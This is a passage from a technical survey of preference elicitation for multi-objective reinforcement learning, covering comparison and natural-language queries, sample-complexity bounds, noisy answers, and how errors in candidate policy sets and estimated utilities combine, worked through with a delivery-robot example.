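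The set preserves the average outcome but not the spread, which matters to users whose utility is nonlinear in single outcomes. For a user who judges each delivery by its worse score, B's true average is 5.4, but set 1 makes it look like 4.8 and set 2 like 6.0. If the alternative is a version of C that always scores (5, 8), which this user values at 5, the user will wrongly reject B after seeing set 1. The program could also misread a correct answer. Driving to the airport takes 54 minutes on average, so a user with linear utility should prefer it to the subway, but someone with a flight to catch may sensibly choose the subway.

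With two objectives, the user has to read at most three runs per policy. With the 11 objectives of the Amsterdam traffic study, the user could have to read 12. Shao and colleagues think such comparisons could be practical for people, but they support the method with proofs, not a user study.

### Asking in words

Language models let users answer in their own words, and one sentence can settle several comparisons. If the robot's user writes that a safety score below 5 is unacceptable, the program learns that B, C and D are all better than A.

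*LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) combines such messages with Bayesian optimisation. A language model asks about the user's goals, then about the results of each round of experiments. It reads all the answers so far and labels pairs of results by which one the user would probably prefer. A Gaussian process with a probit response model learns from these labels and guides the next experiments. On benchmark problems, this did better than both methods that use ordinary comparisons and letting a language model run the whole search, especially when there was little feedback. The probit model allows for random labelling errors but treats them as independent, whereas a language model that misunderstands one sentence may get every label based on it wrong.

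A written description may not be enough to identify the user's favourite, even for a human reader. For *LISTEN to Your Preferences*, Jovine, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked an experienced person in each of several domains, including flights and exam timetables, to describe what they wanted and rank their favourite options. Four other people then chose options based on these descriptions. Their best choices were very good, but many of them picked something that wasn't on the original person's list. A language model picked listed options more consistently, although Jovine and colleagues suspect it was worse at very fine trade-offs.

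The researchers tested two ways of using the description. In one, the language model proposes weights, looks at the winning option and revises the weights. In the other, a tournament, it picks winners from small random batches and then chooses among those winners. The weights worked poorly for a student buying headphones with a strict budget and required features, and much better once the researchers removed those requirements. A weighted sum can't represent firm limits, even though they are easy to put into words. The tournament worked well in both cases.

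*ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) uses a language model to translate a user's requests into weights, priorities, limits or reference points for an optimiser. A second language model played the user and could see the utility of each solution only after requesting it. These are the results for a problem with three objectives and linear utility. The shortfall is a percentage of the gap between the best and worst solutions on the Pareto front.

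| Method | Solutions inspected | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Reference points | 18.1 | 1.6% |
| NIMBUS | 17.8 | 6.4% |
| ParetoChat | 6.1 | 4.2% |
| ParetoChat, told to continue for at least 15 rounds | 10.9 | 1.7% |

The longer conversations nearly matched the reference-point method and required inspecting fewer solutions. With nonlinear utilities, however, ParetoChat had the largest shortfall on all four types of problem. Counting the solutions inspected also leaves out the effort of writing the messages, which is small for a language model but larger for a person.

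Translation can be inconsistent too. In a test on real courier data, a request to minimise delivery delay made the program give delay strict priority. The next request, to minimise pickup duration, had almost the same wording, but the program gave pickup duration a weight of 1 and the other two objectives 0.1 each. Ceyhan recommends showing users the translation so they can correct it.

Some natural-language questions are ordinary rating scales. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) includes a prompt instructing a language model to offer choices such as a five-point scale for how much detail the user wants. Such a scale is easy to answer, but it covers one quality at a time, so a user can ask for both full detail and great brevity without saying which they would give up.

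Asking users about their preferences may also make them trust the resulting recommendations too much. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock, and half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Those who answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood than the others, but they spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones that broke a stated requirement. They were most likely to miss a mistake in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about. For example, someone who had just said they wanted a professional to install the lock might not notice that the installation was scheduled after their deadline. High satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a program has understood its user.

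### Whether richer questions are worth the effort

The best argument for rankings is that users look at fewer options for the same information. If a user watches five videos and compares each new one with the previous winner, they make four comparisons, worth at most 4 bits. Ranking the same five videos can provide 6.9 bits. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) found a similar advantage in simulated driving and landing tasks, where ranking three options taught the program as much as picking the best of five. This fits the theoretical limits, which are 2.6 bits for ranking three options and 2.3 bits for picking the best of five.

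Real users take longer to answer richer questions, such as rankings, and Zintgraf and colleagues' crowd workers chose no better with them than with simpler questions in the same amount of time. Those workers were reading short job offers, though, so looking at another option took little time. Rankings should help more when each option is a long video, provided the list is short enough to remember.

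Adding comparisons to another kind of feedback can improve the result without making the process easier. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), people trained a robot either with demonstrations alone or with demonstrations followed by comparisons. They thought the robot did the task better after the comparisons and preferred that method, but they didn't rate it as significantly easier. Several complained about waiting around 45 seconds for each question, which faster computers can fix, and one found the questions hard to understand.

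Showing users better comparisons may be an easier improvement than asking for a new type of answer. In a study reported in *CRED* (2026), people compared robot trajectories chosen by three methods and rated how easy it was to choose between them on a seven-point scale. The paper's method scored 6.0, and the other two scored 4.5 and 5.0.

The wording of a question also matters. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested questions worded to encourage people to judge behaviour either by the reward it collects or by how far it departs from the best possible decisions. These standards can give opposite answers, since a robot that drives well on a busy street might collect less reward than one that dawdles on an empty street. When the wording matched the program's model of how people answer, the learned rewards led to near-optimal behaviour more often than with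 a neutral question, with no extra effort from the user.

Studies of richer questions also differ in how they judge success. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) taught people to calculate how tasty a mushroom was from a given formula. This let the researchers check every answer, but the effort of answering included arithmetic that someone with their own tastes wouldn't need. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) relied on people's own preferences. Its ten participants answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 richer questions, then judged the behaviour that each set of answers had produced. That test is closer to choosing a policy, where extra answers are wasted effort unless they lead to better behaviour.

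Nearly all the evidence for natural-language conversations still comes from simulated users. *TO-GATE* (2025), which trains a language model to ask better clarifying questions, used GPT-4 to generate the conversations and acknowledges that real people may respond differently. For now, free text seems most useful for finding firm limits and missing objectives, which a comparison of two value vectors may never reveal. The program can then check its interpretation by asking the user to compare actual policies.

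## How many answers are needed

If any of n policies could be the user's favourite, finding it takes at least log₂ n yes-or-no answers in the worst case. Two answers can separate the robot's four policies, and each further answer at most doubles that number, so ten answers can separate at most 1,024. A program with a good prior may need fewer answers for a typical user, but not for every user.

Whether a program can get close to the limit depends on how much it can infer from each answer about policies the user hasn't compared. Suppose a robot has ten policies, each excellent on a different objective and useless on the other nine. The utility of each policy depends on a single weight, so the program learns nothing about the rest from a comparison of two. Every policy except the favourite has to lose at least one comparison, so the program needs nine answers instead of the four that the limit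 allows. If ten policies differ on only two objectives and utility is linear, four answers are enough, because the program can use binary search on the values of w.

### Cutting up the space of weights

With three objectives, the possible weights form a triangle, and each corner represents a user who cares about only one objective. Comparing two policies divides the triangle with a straight line, and the user's answer shows which side their weights are on. With four objectives, the triangle becomes a pyramid and the line becomes a flat plane. Each policy is best for the weights in one region, and the program can stop once all the remaining weights fall within a single region. If each answer halves the remaining space, ten answers reduce it to about a thousandth of its original size.

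Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, used this geometry to count the answers needed for the harder task of ranking all the options. There are 100! ways to rank 100 policies, so finding an arbitrary ranking takes at least 525 answers. But with three objectives and linear utility, the lines for all 4,950 possible comparisons cut the triangle into at most about 12 million pieces, one for each ranking the user could have, so the lower limit falls to 24 answers. For n options, the limit is about 2f log₂ n, where f is the number of weights that can vary freely (one fewer than the number of objectives).

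The algorithm takes the options in random order and compares each new one with those before it, but asks the user only when the earlier answers leave both outcomes possible. At first it has to ask almost every time. Later, the remaining piece is so small that most lines miss it, and the algorithm can work out the answer itself. After j options, the chance that a new comparison requires a question is roughly proportional to 1/j². A new option has j possible comparisons, so the number of questions it needs is roughly proportional to 1/j. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows like log n, so the average total is of order f log n. In simulations with 100 options, the algorithm never asked more than twice the minimum number of questions.

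This result requires the program to know where every option lies, which for policies means knowing their value vectors. The user must never make a mistake and must rank options by their distance from an ideal point, a model that also covers linear utility. The count is an average over all possible rankings, assuming that none is much more likely than the others. Jamieson and Nowak found that even with two free dimensions, the options can be arranged so that some users would have to answer at least n − 1 questions.

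*Active classification with comparison queries* (2017) reports a similar divide in the number of questions needed to learn which of n items a user likes. About log n questions are enough if the items aren't too close to the border between liked and disliked, or if each item can be described with a limited number of digits. Without such conditions, the worst case takes on the order of n questions.

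The saving also depends on choosing each question based on the previous answers. With 100 options and two free dimensions, a random selection must include at least 3,500 of the 4,950 comparisons to have an even chance of determining the ranking. In *As you like it*, Massimino and Davenport (2018) studied how precisely comparisons can locate the user's ideal point. With randomly generated pairs, the number of answers needed is roughly the number of dimensions divided by the permitted error, so ten times the precision takes about ten times as many answers. Adapting the pairs to previous answers takes far fewer, because if each answer halves the remaining range, the same improvement takes only three or four more answers per dimension.

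### Finding the weights by mixing policies

A program that can compare only the candidate policies may have no question that splits the remaining possible weights roughly in half. Shao and colleagues avoid this problem by also asking about mixtures of policies, so the number of questions doesn't depend on the number of policies. They assume that the program knows the environment well enough to calculate the best policy for any weights, and that there is a "do nothing" policy that scores zero on every objective.

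Suppose the delivery robot can stay in its depot and score (0, 0). Its user has w = 0.5 and cannot perceive differences in utility of 0.1 or less.

1. **Choose a benchmark.** The program finds the best policy for each objective, which gives A (10, 2) for speed and D (1, 9) for safety, and asks the user which is better. A is worth 6 to this user and D is worth 5, so A becomes the benchmark.
2. **Complete the basis.** The program looks for policies whose value vectors point in new directions, until combinations of them can produce every other value vector. It calculates which policy goes furthest in a direction at right angles to A. This is D, and with two objectives the basis is now complete. The user answers no questions in this step.
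3. **Find the ratio of the utilities.** The program asks whether the user would rather have D every day, or A on some share of days and no deliveries on the others. It adjusts the share by binary search until the user can't tell the difference.
4. **Solve for the weights.** The program finds the weights that make the two options in the last question equally good, and calculates the best policy for them.

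The third step goes like this:

| Share of days with A | Utility of the mixture | Utility of D | User's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 5 | D |
| 0.75 | 4.50 | 5 | D |
| 0.875 | 5.25 | 5 | Mixture |
| 0.8125 | 4.88 | 5 | D |
| 0.84375 | 5.06 | 5 | Can't tell |

The program concludes that D is worth about 0.844 times as much as A. The true ratio is 0.833. If w₁ is the weight on speed and w₂ the weight on safety, then

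0.844 × (10w₁ + 2w₂) = w₁ + 9w₂

This gives w₁ = 0.496 when the weights are scaled to add up to 1, and the best policy for that weight is B. The program has asked six questions, although two were enough to choose among the robot's four policies. But it would ask the same six if the robot had a million policies. The published version starts its search at a ratio of 4 and would ask three more questions, whose answers already follow from the user's choice of A over D.

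The benchmark has to be a policy the user likes, because the ratios would mean little if the benchmark were worth almost nothing. The first step ensures this. With k objectives, at least one contributes at least 1/k of the best policy's utility, and the policy that specialises in that objective does at least as well on it. Allowing for small differences the user can't perceive, the benchmark is worth at least 1/(2k) of the best possible utility.

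These questions are less natural than "B or C?", since few people have thought about how many days without deliveries they would accept in exchange for faster deliveries. The weighted sets of runs described earlier can show the user what each mixture involves, but the user still has to judge when two very different options are equally good. Scoring the "do nothing" policy also needs care, because a parked robot has no accidents. Its safety score is zero only if the score counts something like parcels delivered without incident.

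### What the theorem guarantees

Shao and colleagues prove that the method needs a number of comparisons of order k log(k/ε), and that the utility loss is at most of order

(√k + 1)^(d + 14/3) × ε^(1/3)

Here k is the number of objectives, d is the number of independent directions among the value vectors, and ε is the largest difference in utility that the user cannot perceive. If a third objective were always twice the second, k would be 3 but d would be only 2.

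The cube root comes from balancing two losses. When policies hardly differ in some direction, a user with limited perception may not perceive the effect of a large error in the weights for that direction, although that error also matters less. Suppose the program ignores every direction in which no policy reaches further than δ. Ignoring these directions adds a loss of order δ, and the errors in the remaining directions add a loss of order ε/δ². The two losses are equal when δ³ = ε, which makes both of order ε^(1/3).

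The version in the theorem keeps every direction, and each additional weak direction can multiply the error by √k + 1. A variant drops the weak directions, which reduces the factor in front of ε^(1/3) to k^(13/6). This variant has to choose δ in advance, so it needs an estimate of ε. The program can estimate ε by asking the user to compare the benchmark with a slightly diluted version. The robot's user would stop noticing the difference when the diluted version made no deliveries on only about one day in 60.

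The table leaves out all constants and takes logarithms to base 2, so only the growth from row to row means much.

| Objectives (k = d) | Comparisons, for ε = 0.01 | Loss factor in the theorem | Loss factor in the variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 360 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 45 | 85,000 | 33 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.2 billion | 150 |

The number of questions stays reasonable, but the main theorem gives no useful guarantee with ten objectives. Even these factors are a little optimistic, because the proof in the paper's appendix ends with an exponent of d + 16/3, and both factors are calculated as if the maximum length of a value vector were constant, although it grows with √k.

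Halving the guaranteed loss requires ε to be eight times smaller. More questions can't achieve this, because ε depends on how finely the user can distinguish between options. Once two options seem equal to the user, asking again won't reveal a finer preference. A user who was eight times as discerning would need to answer only about three more questions per objective, since log₂ 8 = 3. The guarantee may be too pessimistic, however. Shao and colleagues don't know whether the cube-root dependence on ε is necessary, and they give an example in which the method looks fragile but the error is still only about 2.4 times ε.

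### When answers contain random errors

The theorem doesn't allow for random mistakes, because its user always gives the right answer when the difference is above ε. The simplest way to deal with mistakes is to repeat each question and accept the majority answer. If the robot's user is right 80% of the time, the majority of nine answers is right 98% of the time, so the robot's two questions become 18. Stopping as soon as one answer is three ahead is just as reliable and takes about five answers per question on average.

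Repeating a question helps much less when the options are close in utility. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) show in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* that if the user makes no mistakes, well-chosen questions can recover k weights to within an acceptable error h with on the order of k log(√k/h) answers. If the user sometimes makes mistakes, their method repeats each question a number of times proportional to 1/(p − ½)², where p is the chance of a correct answer when the weights are only just far enough from the dividing line to matter. When the gap in utility is small, halving it halves p − ½, which quadruples the number of repetitions.

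For a user with w = 0.8, B is worth 2 more than C, and under the logistic response model with c = 1 the user chooses correctly 88% of the time. The majority of three answers is then right 96% of the time. With w = 0.45, the gap is only 0.25 and the user is right 56% of the time, so 95% confidence takes around 170 answers. But this user would lose only 0.25 under the wrong policy. Accepting their first answer gives an expected loss of 0.11, compared with 0.24 for the user with w = 0.8. The number of answers needed to find the best policy therefore has no upper limit, but a program that accepts a small loss can stop early.

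The binary search over mixtures narrows to comparisons between options of nearly equal value. In its last question above, the mixture is worth 5.06 and D is worth 5, so a logistic user would choose correctly only 52% of the time. The method would need substantial changes to work for such a user.

Jamieson and Nowak also consider a person who gives the same wrong answer every time, so repeating the question doesn't help. To decide whether X ranks above Y, their robust algorithm asks the user to compare both with other options that probably lie between them. It then counts how many of those options the user ranks below X and above Y. They tested it on people's judgements of how similar 100 sounds were. On average, it used 14.5% of the possible comparisons (about 700 answers) when it placed the sounds in two dimensions, and 18.5% in three. It still disagreed with people's judgements on about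 30% of pairs. The best fit to all the data disagreed on 21% to 23%, so most of the error came from the geometric model or from inconsistencies in the judgements.

Mistakes can also be informative. Ge and colleagues point out that if one option in every pair is better on all objectives, a user who never errs always picks it and reveals nothing about the weights, however many pairs they see. Suppose the robot's user compares B (8, 6) with a policy at (5, 5). A logistic user would wrongly reject B 27% of the time if they cared only about safety, and 5% of the time if they cared only about speed. The program could estimate w from the error rate only if the user's reliability were already known.

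### Curved utilities and unknown environments

If the only assumption is that utility is monotonic, geometry no longer reduces the number of questions. Any ranking of the undominated policies is possible, so finding the best of n takes n − 1 comparisons, as in a knockout tournament. The robot's original four policies would take three questions instead of two.

Programs therefore make an assumption weaker than linearity. The ideal-point model, for example, allows a user to want a robot that is neither too slow nor too fast, and Jamieson and Nowak's average count still applies. Programs can also add terms such as speed × safety and treat them as extra objectives. By Ge and colleagues' formula, with an accepted error of 0.01 and constants left out, the number of answers rises from 83 for 10 weights to about 12,000 for the 1,023 coefficients of Le and Haddawy's model. The formula also assumes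 that the program can construct an option with any combination of terms, which is impossible here because a policy with a speed of 2 and a safety of 2 must have a product of 4.

When the environment is unknown, the program can't calculate the basis policies or their value vectors exactly. Shao and colleagues suggest first learning a model of the environment and then applying their method to it. The questions stay much the same, but the robot needs trial runs, and the guaranteed bound on the loss grows with the errors in the model.

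### Bounds from 2025 and 2026

Recent work drops some of these assumptions, mostly for a single unknown reward instead of weights on known objectives. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) study agents that learn from comparisons of whole runs in general sequential tasks, and give guarantees on both the regret during learning and the quality of the final policy. To reduce the number of questions, an improved version of their method collects a batch of run pairs and uses experimental design, a statistical method for choosing the measurements that together give the most information. Several people can then answer at the same time. In their experiments, this version was competitive with learning from programmed rewards and needed few answers.

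*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) allows nonlinear rewards and logistic errors. Bounds for logistic answers often include a constant, κ, that grows very large when some options are far better than others, because nearly certain answers give little information about the size of a difference. With c = 1, a user picks the better option 99.3% of the time when the gap is 5 and 99.8% of the time when it is 6, so telling these gaps apart takes many answers. The paper introduces a new measure of complexity that avoids an unfavourable dependence on κ, and proves that comparisons are as statistically efficient as observing the rewards directly. This result concerns regret in bandits and doesn't establish that a particular number of answers is enough to choose a policy.

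For a fixed collection of answers, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) gives a bound on how many pairs the learned reward puts in the right order. For any gap t, that share is at least

(share of pairs whose true gap is at least t) − C / (t²λ)

C becomes smaller as the number of answers grows, and λ measures how well the comparisons connect the options. If the robot's user compares W with X and Y with Z but never compares an option from one pair with an option from the other, nothing connects the two scales, and the answers can't show whether X is better than Y. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) examines how the gaps and the connections change when one of the options in each comparison is the best of N candidates.

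Learning the objectives themselves is harder still. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) claims tight bounds on the number of noisy comparisons needed to approximate a Pareto front, under conditions that make the rewards identifiable. Those conditions matter because, in Drago and colleagues' model, more answers can't determine the rewards once three or more objectives conflict. Their method also requires the number of objectives in advance, and finding the smallest number that explains a set of answers is computationally intractable in general.

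### What people have actually answered

The Amsterdam traffic study is a rare case where theory can be compared with practice, because its two experts chose among 75 undominated settings with 11 objectives. The table again omits constants.

| Basis for the count | Pairwise answers |
|---|---|
| Lower limit for any method | 7 |
| Monotonic utility, no mistakes | 74 |
| Ge and colleagues, weights accurate to 0.01, no mistakes | 92 |
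| Shao and colleagues, ε = 0.01 | 111 |
| Expert 1 | 22 |
| Expert 2 | 20 |

The experts gave far fewer answers than the guarantees require, but they had no assurance of finding their best setting. The formulas for linear utility also give the number of answers needed to estimate every weight to a fixed precision, even if the choice among the 75 settings doesn't depend on it. With so few settings and so many objectives, a knockout, which compares settings in pairs and drops the loser each time, needs fewer answers than either formula gives.

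How long the questions take to answer depends on what people have to look at. Zintgraf and colleagues' crowd workers read short job offers, and at their pace 111 questions would take about seven minutes. Adikari and colleagues watched pairs of videos, and at their pace the same number would take about 17 minutes. A motivated user could manage that, but asking each question nine times to allow for mistakes would take 999 answers, which is over an hour with job offers and about two and a half hours with videos.

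## How errors in the policy set and in the estimated utility combine

However many questions the user answers, the program can only recommend a policy it has learned, and it compares policies using estimated scores. Let V* be the value vector of the policy this user would like best out of all those the robot could run, V° the best one in the candidate set, and V′ the one the program chooses. The utility loss is then

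u(V*) − u(V′) = [u(V*) − u(V°)] + [u(V°) − u(V′)]

The first bracket is the coverage gap, the loss from having an incomplete set. The second is the selection loss, from choosing wrongly within the set. Neither can be negative.

The coverage gap is small if the set has a good substitute for every missing policy. Suppose that for every policy the robot could run, the set contains one that is at most 0.5 worse on each objective. If utility is linear, the gap is at most 0.5, because a weighted average of the shortfalls can't exceed the largest one.

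The selection loss depends on the program's estimate of each candidate's utility. Let q° and q′ be its estimates for the best candidate and the chosen one, and let e be its largest error for any candidate. The program chose the policy with the higher estimate, so q′ is at least q°, and

u(V°) ≤ q° + e ≤ q′ + e ≤ u(V′) + 2e

The selection loss is therefore at most 2e. The errors themselves have two sources. If û is the estimated utility function and V̂ a policy's estimated value vector, the error for that policy is

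û(V̂) − u(V) = [û(V̂) − u(V̂)] + [u(V̂) − u(V)]

The first bracket is the error in the estimate of how much the user likes a given pair of scores, and the second is the error in the scores themselves.

### Losses that don't add up

For the robot's user with w = 0.5, policies A, B, C and D are worth 6, 7, 6.5 and 5. In the table, we assume that the scores are exact and that B is the best policy the robot could run.

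| Estimated w | Candidate set | Choice | Coverage gap | Selection loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | All four | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.35 | All four | C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 (correct) | B missing | C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | B missing | A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.35 | B missing | C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

With the full set, an estimate of 0.6 causes no loss, because B is best for any w between 0.4 and 2/3. If B is missing from the set, the user loses 0.5 in utility even if the program knows w exactly. With both errors, the program picks A and the user loses 1.0, twice the sum of the separate losses. This happens because, without B, the choice is between A and C, which are equally good at w = 0.545, so an estimate only slightly more than 0.045 too high leads to the wrong choice.

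The combined loss can also be smaller than the sum. An estimate of 0.35 causes a loss of 0.5 with the full set, and so does omitting B alone. Together they also cause a loss of 0.5, because with that estimate the program wouldn't have chosen B anyway. A developer who tests the learning algorithm with perfect weights and the questions with a perfect set can therefore overestimate or underestimate the combined loss.

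The bound of 2e is often loose. An estimate of 0.6 overestimates A's utility by 0.8 and underestimates D's by 0.8, so the bound is 1.6, although the selection loss is 0 or 0.5. If the program overestimated every policy's utility by 3, the bound would be 6, but the program would still choose the same policy because the error is shared. A tighter bound is the program's overestimate of the chosen policy's utility minus its overestimate of the best policy's utility.

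### When the scores are wrong too

Suppose the program estimates B at (7.6, 5.8) instead of (8, 6), and C at (5.4, 8.2) instead of (5, 8). Each error is smaller than 0.5, the standard error of an average over 100 deliveries in the earlier example. Even if the program knows exactly that w = 0.5, it calculates a utility of 6.7 for B and 6.8 for C, so it chooses C and the user loses 0.5. This loss is close to the bound of 0.6 because the program underestimates B and overestimates C.

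If the program wrongly estimates w as 0.6, it calculates 6.88 for B and 6.52 for C, and correctly chooses B. The two mistakes cancel, so correcting only the weight would make the recommendation worse.

Wrong scores can also distort the estimated weights, depending on what the user sees. Suppose the program estimates B's scores as (7, 6), and a user with w = 0.42 watches videos of B and C. The user prefers B because its true utility to them is 6.84, compared with 6.74 for C. The program interprets this answer using its own scores and wrongly infers that w is above 0.5. It avoids this error if it shows the user its own scores and stores them with the answer, though it may still choose the wrong policy.

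A bandit agent has to handle both errors at once. In their 2025 proof, Cao and colleagues separate the bad pulls made while the estimated weights are accurate enough from those made while they aren't. They treat the accurate cases as if the weights were known but the gap between the best arm and its rivals were smaller. For example, an estimated weight of 0.6 still puts the robot's option B first, but its lead shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4, so a smaller error in the scores can change the choice.

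### Questions about scores estimated from records

Companies often choose between versions of a product by running each one on real users, perhaps for two weeks each. *IMO3* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) replaces these trials with estimates from records of the current system. Each record contains a situation, the action the system took and the resulting reward vector. The method elicits the preferences of the system's designer and assumes that the designer's utility is linear.

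Their main estimator reweights the records. If the current system takes the fast route on 20% of wet days and a new policy would take it on 60%, each recorded fast trip on a wet day counts three times. The method caps these multipliers at a number M, because a few records with very large multipliers would make the estimates erratic. It then works as follows:

1. The program draws L random weight vectors and calculates the best policy for each, according to the estimated scores.
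2. It decides how often to ask about each of these policies.
3. It shows the designer one policy's estimated scores and asks whether they are acceptable. It repeats this for T answers, choosing policies at random with the frequencies from step 2.
4. It finds the weights that make the answers most probable and returns the policy with the highest estimated utility.

Answers to accept-or-reject questions follow the logistic response model, in which the probability of answering "acceptable" is 1 / (1 + exp(−w·V̂)). The designer's unstated standard, such as the current system, therefore has a utility of zero.

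Step 2 uses a G-optimal design, which minimises the largest variance of the estimated utility over all the policies. If αᵢ is the share of questions about policy i, the program chooses the shares that minimise

g = max over i of V̂ᵢᵀG⁻¹V̂ᵢ, where G = Σⱼ αⱼV̂ⱼV̂ⱼᵀ

For the robot's four policies, the best design assigns half of the questions to A and half to D, which gives g = 2. B and C are combinations of these two extremes, so the program can estimate their utilities without asking about them. Wang and colleagues also tried adapting the questions to earlier answers, but this didn't improve the results.

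They prove that, with high probability, the utility loss is at most

L exp(−Δ²c²T / 2g) + 2‖w‖ √(dM² ln(2d/δ) / 2N)

Δ is the smallest gap in utility between the best policy and any other, and c is the smallest slope of the response curve at the policies' utilities. In the second term, ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, d is the number of objectives, N is the number of records, and δ is the permitted probability of failure.

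The first term falls exponentially with the number of answers, but the rate can be very low. Dividing the robot's scores by 10 puts its utilities between 0 and 1, as the theorem requires. For w = 0.5, Δ is then 0.05 and c is at most 0.22. With L = 4, the first term stays above 1, the largest possible loss, for the first 45,000 answers and reaches 0.01 after about 195,000.

The second term falls with the square root of N, so halving it takes four times as many records. More questions can't reduce it, because the designer's answers only provide information about w. If the records make C look better than B for this user, a program that has the exact w will still choose C. With 20,000 records, M = 10 and δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.21 for the robot, about four times B's real lead over C.

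Even this may be too optimistic. The proof assumes that the estimates are correct on average, which is true only for policies whose multipliers never exceed M. For other policies, the cap creates an error that more records don't remove. The proof also bounds the error of a policy fixed in advance, but the program picks a policy because its estimates look good, so it tends to pick one it has overestimated. One test problem has five situations and ten actions, so there are 100,000 ways to assign an action to each situation. A bound that covered all of these at once would be nearly twice as large.

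Wang and colleagues tested the method on the design of a car's front end for crash safety, investment in 48 stocks, news recommendation and a standard benchmark. The simulated designer had random weights and answered according to the logistic model after seeing the estimated scores. They averaged each result over 500 runs.

With 20,000 records, the method did as well as or better than asking about random policies, asking about the best policies for random weights, and a version of Thompson sampling, across different numbers of answers. Its loss exceeded that of a version given the true scores by a roughly constant amount, however many answers it had. With 100 answers, this gap in loss was large when there were few records and disappeared when there were enough. These results match the two terms of the bound, although the simulated designer followed the program's assumptions exactly.

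### Trading records for questions

In sequential tasks, the program also has to learn from its records how the environment responds to actions. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) fit a model of the environment to recorded runs, use it to simulate new runs, and ask the user to compare the simulated runs. The program simulates only policies that would be best under some reward consistent with the answers so far. It also penalises situations that the records cover poorly, because its predictions there are unreliable.

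Their bound on the loss has one term for errors in the environment model and another for errors in the learned reward. If the first source alone causes a loss of ε_T, the number of comparisons needed to reach a total loss of ε is proportional to

1 / (ε − ε_T)²

Suppose the target is a loss of 20. If better records reduce ε_T from 15 to 10, the program needs a quarter as many comparisons. The number of comparisons grows without limit as ε_T approaches 20. Pace and colleagues note that ε_T isn't strictly a lower bound on the loss, and in the robot example a wrong weight canceled the effect of wrong scores.

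They tested this by counting how many comparisons a program needed to get within 20 points of the best return on a 100-point scale. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, their method needed 225, compared with 642 for a method that selected the recorded runs with the most uncertainty. A method that could try treatments directly in the simulation needed only 75. In a separate test on a small task, fewer records greatly increased the number of comparisons needed.

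With a simulator, a developer can generate enough data for every possible user in advance. *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026) studies a program that collects one dataset and can then calculate a near-optimal policy for any linear weights without using the simulator again. If that policy is within ε of the best for the estimated weights ŵ, the user's loss is at most

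ε + (w − ŵ)·(V* − V′)

Because the program calculates a policy for the estimated weights instead of picking one from a fixed list, ε replaces the coverage gap. According to an earlier analysis, a dataset of order mSAH³/ε² is enough to estimate the utilities of actions to within ε for all weights. Here m is the number of objectives, S the number of states, A the number of actions and H the effective length of the task. The new paper works out more precisely how the required dataset size depends on m.

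### How accurate the scores have to be

Durand and Gagné (2017), in *Estimating Quality in Multi-Objective Bandits Optimization*, ask how wrong the scores can be before the user's best option changes. They give each option a preference radius. If every estimated score is within its option's radius of the true score, the best option still comes out on top. For linear utility with weights that add up to 1, an error of ρ on every score changes the utility by at most ρ, so the radii only have to satisfy

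gap in utility > ρ(best option) + ρ(other option)

For the robot's user with w = 0.5, B leads C by 0.5, A by 1 and D by 2. If B's radius is just under 0.25, C's can be the same, A's can be 0.75 and D's can be 1.75. With a standard deviation of 5 per delivery, keeping two standard errors within each radius takes about 1,600 deliveries each for B and C, 180 for A and 33 for D.

The radii depend on the user, so a wrong weight can lead the program to measure the wrong policies. At w = 0.6, A appears to be B's closest rival, so by the same calculation the program would run A and B 2,500 times each but C, B's real rival, only about 160 times.

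Durand and Gagné point out that a user can choose wrongly from the estimates even when the Pareto front has been found correctly. The robot's estimates of (7.6, 5.8) for B and (5.4, 8.2) for C leave all four policies on the front but reverse this user's choice. Durand and Gagné also use the radius to prove a regret bound for Thompson sampling, but with two objectives the bound contains a constant of about 26 billion.

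Firm limits can make the radius very small. Suppose a user wants the fastest policy with a safety score of at least 6. B scores exactly 6, so its radius is zero. If the program underestimates B's safety by 0.01, it will reject B and recommend C, which is three points slower.

### Weight errors that do no harm

A large error in the weights may have little effect on the choice. Shao and colleagues give an example with three policies whose value vectors are (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, η), where η is very small. The user can barely perceive the third objective's effect, so the program may estimate its weight very badly. But their method still picks the third policy because it has the highest value on the third objective. If η is 0.01, an error of 5 in this weight changes any policy's utility by at most 0.05.

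Shao and colleagues bound the error in the policies' utilities directly because the usual proof would give a useless result here. That proof bounds the error in the weights and multiplies it by the greatest possible length of a value vector. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* similarly distinguishes between recovering a user's rewards and choosing a policy with low regret.

If every policy has the same score on an objective, the weight on that objective can't affect the choice. For example, if all of the robot's policies are equally quiet, the program doesn't need an estimate of how much the user cares about noise. But if the robot later gets a faster, louder motor, the user's earlier answers will no longer be enough, even if their preferences haven't changed.

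### When the utility has the wrong form

More answers can bring the program closer to the best utility function of the type it assumes, but they can't correct a wrong assumption about the type. For example, the user who judges each policy by the worse of its two average scores prefers E (6.5, 6.9) to B by 0.5. A program that assumes linear utility asks "B or C?" and "A or B?", and the user says B both times. The program infers that w is between 0.4 and 2/3, recommends B and calculates a worst-case loss of zero, although the user loses 0.5.

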